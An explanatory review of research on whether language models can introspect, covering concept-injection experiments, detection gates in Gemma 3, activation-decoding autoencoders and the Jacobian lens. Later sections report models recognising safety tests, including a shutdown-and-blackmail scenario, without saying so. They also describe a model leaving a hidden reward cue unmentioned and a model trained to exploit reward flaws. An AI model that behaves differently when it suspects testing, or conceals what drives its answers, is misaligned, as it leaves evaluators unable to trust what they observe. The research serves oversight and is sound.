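Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought", then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial was a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect something before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because an injected pattern for bread tends to make a model talk about bread. A model that had already mentioned bread for no apparent reason could infer the interference from its own words.

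Of nine Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the nine claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions that it would normally answer no.

Most trials still failed. Models tended to miss weak injections and to write nonsense after strong ones. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even the successful answers included claims nobody could check, such as descriptions of how the injected thought felt.

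### A planted word that seemed intended

In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injections to Opus 4.1. He gave it a sentence about a crooked painting and asked for the word that came to mind, but wrote "bread" as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically apologised and called the word an accident. It was less likely to do so if he had injected the pattern for "bread" while it was reading the sentence. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word had a smaller effect, and injecting the pattern for "bread" after the planted answer had no similar effect.

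The model was therefore relying on activations from before the answer, not only on how odd the word looked in the conversation. These activations may have recorded what it had been about to say. But the injection may also have made bread seem naturally associated with the painting, and the model could then have judged the word reasonable without using any record of a plan.

After accepting the word, Opus 4.1 produced the explanation that it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" followed a line about a crooked painting. This could not have been the real reason, as with the reasons people gave when defending a photograph they had not chosen. The model's activations had contributed to its judgement of whether the answer was its own, but its explanation did not identify where the answer had come from.

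### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts and two large models whose parameters are public. The table gives each model's best results at any layer, averaged over several injection strengths.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept | False alarms without an injection |
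|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These percentages exclude incoherent answers, and detection fell to about 4 per cent at the worst layers. There were few trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10 per cent for Qwen and 6 per cent for Llama.

Some of the detections may reflect a general tendency to answer yes to strange questions. After strong injections at layer 30, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. But at layer 30 and a few others, it reported its own injections more often than it answered yes to any of these questions, so this tendency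 can't explain all its detections.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detecting that a concept has been injected and naming that concept are separate abilities. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 per cent. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things unrelated to the injected concept. If the models had partial information about the concept, one would expect more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

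Two changes to the experiment also affected how well the model named the concept much more than how well it detected the injection. The model originally replied "Ok" to the explanation of the experiment. When the researchers replaced this reply with the concept itself, such as "Bread", correct naming improved more than detection at every layer. At layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6 to 24 per cent, while its detection rate rose by at most about 11 percentage points at any layer. Stopping the injection before the model began to answer hardly affected detection, but at later layers it made Qwen much less likely to mention the concept.

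The timing of Qwen's guesses fits the same account. In one set of trials, wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects something unusual, then either guesses or is pushed towards the right word by the injected pattern. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

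The wrong guesses don't rule out that the model sometimes recognises the concept and says "apple" when it doesn't. Such a model would make the same mistakes, because its recognitions would all count as correct answers. Stopping the injection early did not significantly affect naming at layers 20 to 40. The experiments show that a model can detect an injection without being able to name the concept, but they don't show that it never has direct information about the concept.

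### How Gemma 3 detects an injection

When Lindsey's results came out, Anthropic speculated in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) that models might have a mechanism for detecting anomalies, perhaps one that developed to catch inconsistencies in ordinary text. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found something of this kind in Gemma 3 27B. They used a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many simpler components, called features.

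Some features, called gates, push the model towards answering "No" when someone asks whether it detects an injected thought. An injected pattern activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different early features, but these suppress the same gates. With enough suppression, the model no longer defaults to "No" and can report the injection.

The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. When they injected a concept but held the most important gates at their usual levels, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the suppressed levels into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25 per cent of the time. Holding the gates at their usual levels had less effect on naming. When the researchers made the model begin its answer by saying it had detected a thought, it still named the concept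 46 per cent of the time, down from 58 per cent. This supports the separation between detection and naming.

It also shows that Gemma's reports are grounded in the disturbance. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because a pattern for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

Gemma acquired this ability during the training that turned it into a chatbot. Before that, it reported detecting an injection about as often when there was none (42 per cent) as when there was one. Some of the same training may also make models less likely to report what they detect. When the researchers removed an activation pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 11 to 64 per cent, though false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. A model may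 therefore be able to report more than it does when asked in the ordinary way.

### An injected concept is not an ordinary cue

A bank's model that reliably detected injections might still be unable to explain its decisions. If it has learned from past decisions to treat certain addresses as a reason for refusal, nothing unusual happens inside it when an address leads to a refusal, so a mechanism that reacts to anomalies would not detect the address's influence.

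Naming a concept doesn't show that a model can report the concept's influence, because a model can represent an applicant's address without being able to identify whether the address changed its decision. Researchers could test whether a model can identify such effects by injecting a concept while it decides, and using many repeated runs to find which decisions the injection tends to change. They could then ask the model whether the concept affected each decision. If the model answered yes whenever it detected an injection, its answers would not show that it could identify the injection's effect.

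Reports about states that nobody has injected are harder to check, and they can change with the wording of the situation. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the impossible task of submitting data to a program that rejected every attempt with a new complaint. With each action, the models rated how unpleasant their current state was, from 1 to 7. Some runs included a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring the model to a neutral state, but it only returned a message that it had done so.

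After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although they were no closer to finishing the task. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on every model. The relief-themed description still produced the drop when the tool returned a plainer message. Telling the models to ignore such language did not remove the effect in two of the four.

This doesn't establish that the ratings were false. The task stayed the same, but the words may have changed the models' activations, and the ratings may have reflected that change. Szeider accepts both readings. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going. Researchers would have to measure the models' internal states separately to learn whether the ratings described them accurately.

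### Translating activations into words

Researchers can train another network to describe a model's activations instead of asking the model itself. Earlier decoders learned from questions with known answers, such as what instructions the model had received, which limited their training to information that researchers could already identify. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a training signal that doesn't require descriptions already known to be correct.

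Their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation pattern, *h*, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only these paragraphs and tries to recover the original numbers. Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, and the verbaliser earns a higher reward the smaller those errors are. A useful description must therefore contain information that distinguishes this activation pattern from others.

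This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A reconstruction's score is the share of the variation in the activations that it recovers. If guessing the average pattern gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The systems scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 once finished.

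One example comes close to identifying the evidence behind an answer. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model answered "42" and never mentioned the reward, although descriptions of its activations did. Researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind was less effective.

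The decoder had therefore found a cue that the model left out, and the edit confirmed that the cue mattered. Removing the formula from the prompt would have confirmed this too, but only someone who already suspected the formula would have had reason to try it. The example was simple, however, and the decoders that Karvonen and colleagues tried on ordinary prompts almost never connected a cue to the behaviour.

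### Decoded and stated awareness of being tested

Anthropic used the method to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail him and never wrote that the situation might be a test. According to a description of its activations, however, the situation felt like "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

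The Decoder's news report *AI safety tests have a new problem* states that decoded awareness of being tested appeared in more than 5 per cent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, while stated awareness was close to zero in most of them.

The exact rates depend on how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted. They decoded activations at 50 random places in each conversation and counted the conversation as aware if any one description mentioned a test. If just one description in a thousand did so by mistake, about 5 per cent of conversations would count as aware:

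1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049

The researchers also examined ordinary use and found decoded awareness in 2 of 50 coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. It also fell when they made test scenarios more realistic. These comparisons are good evidence that the model sometimes represents a test without mentioning it, but they don't show how often this affects its behaviour.

### Detecting a decoder's errors

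A decoder can also confabulate. Its general claims about a text are accurate 64 per cent of the time and its specific claims 24 per cent, according to The Decoder's article. A description might correctly identify a text's subject as Korean history but include a king whom the text never mentions. Researchers can catch such mistakes by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects in this way.

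Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a decoder's claim about an activation was more likely to be true when it also appeared in descriptions of activations at neighbouring words. But a decoder could repeat the same mistake, particularly if the text strongly suggests it.

Another check is to delete a claim from the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, as it should if the claim describes something in the activations. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims reliably. A false claim may also help the reconstructor, since even the name of the wrong Korean king indicates that the text is about Korean history.

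The two parts could develop a private code, as the selector and predictor can in networks that highlight words. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the words' ordinary meaning probably carried most of the information.

A stronger test is to use a decoder on a model when researchers already know the hidden cause of its behaviour. In one such test, automated investigators tried to explain the behaviour of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. According to The Decoder, investigators with decoded descriptions but no access to the training data found the cause in only 12 per cent of runs, though those using other tools almost never did.

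### Which internal states can reach words

A decoder may describe information that the model itself can't report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out which internal representations a model is able to put into words. For each layer, they calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

which measures how a small change in the activations at that layer affects the final layer, both at the current word and later. They averaged this over a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation pattern by *J* and applying the network's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. A high score for "France" means that the pattern generally makes the model more likely to say "France" at some point, even if it won't do so in this text.

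The researchers call this tool the *Jacobian lens*, and they call the set of activation patterns that combine a few such words the *J-space*. By construction, the model is ready to express these patterns. More surprisingly, they also found that the model uses the patterns to reason. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent.

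Most of the model's processing takes place outside the J-space. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with complex reasoning. Anthropic's summary adds that recalling simple facts does not depend on the J-space either. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that people can report only the small share of brain activity that the brain makes widely available. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful scrutiny, but it isn't an independent replication.

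Suppose an applicant's religion influences a bank's model entirely through processing outside the J-space. However insistently it was asked about the decision, the model would have no representation of that influence ready to put into words. It could mention religion only by inferring from the application or from general knowledge that religion might have mattered, as an outsider could.

In another case, the religion might appear in the J-space but not in the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during safety tests, even when the model did not write that it suspected a test. Removing these representations sometimes led the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not, so at least some of the unstated recognition affected its behaviour.

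The lens can't reliably distinguish these two cases. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss a religion whose name takes several. It also gives mostly unreadable results in roughly the first third of the network. A word that appears may be there only because the model processed the form, so researchers would still have to remove the representation and see whether the decision changes.

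Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. The model's behaviour therefore shared a cause with what it was ready to say. But the training had created that cause, so the result doesn't show that a model can report the influences it already had.
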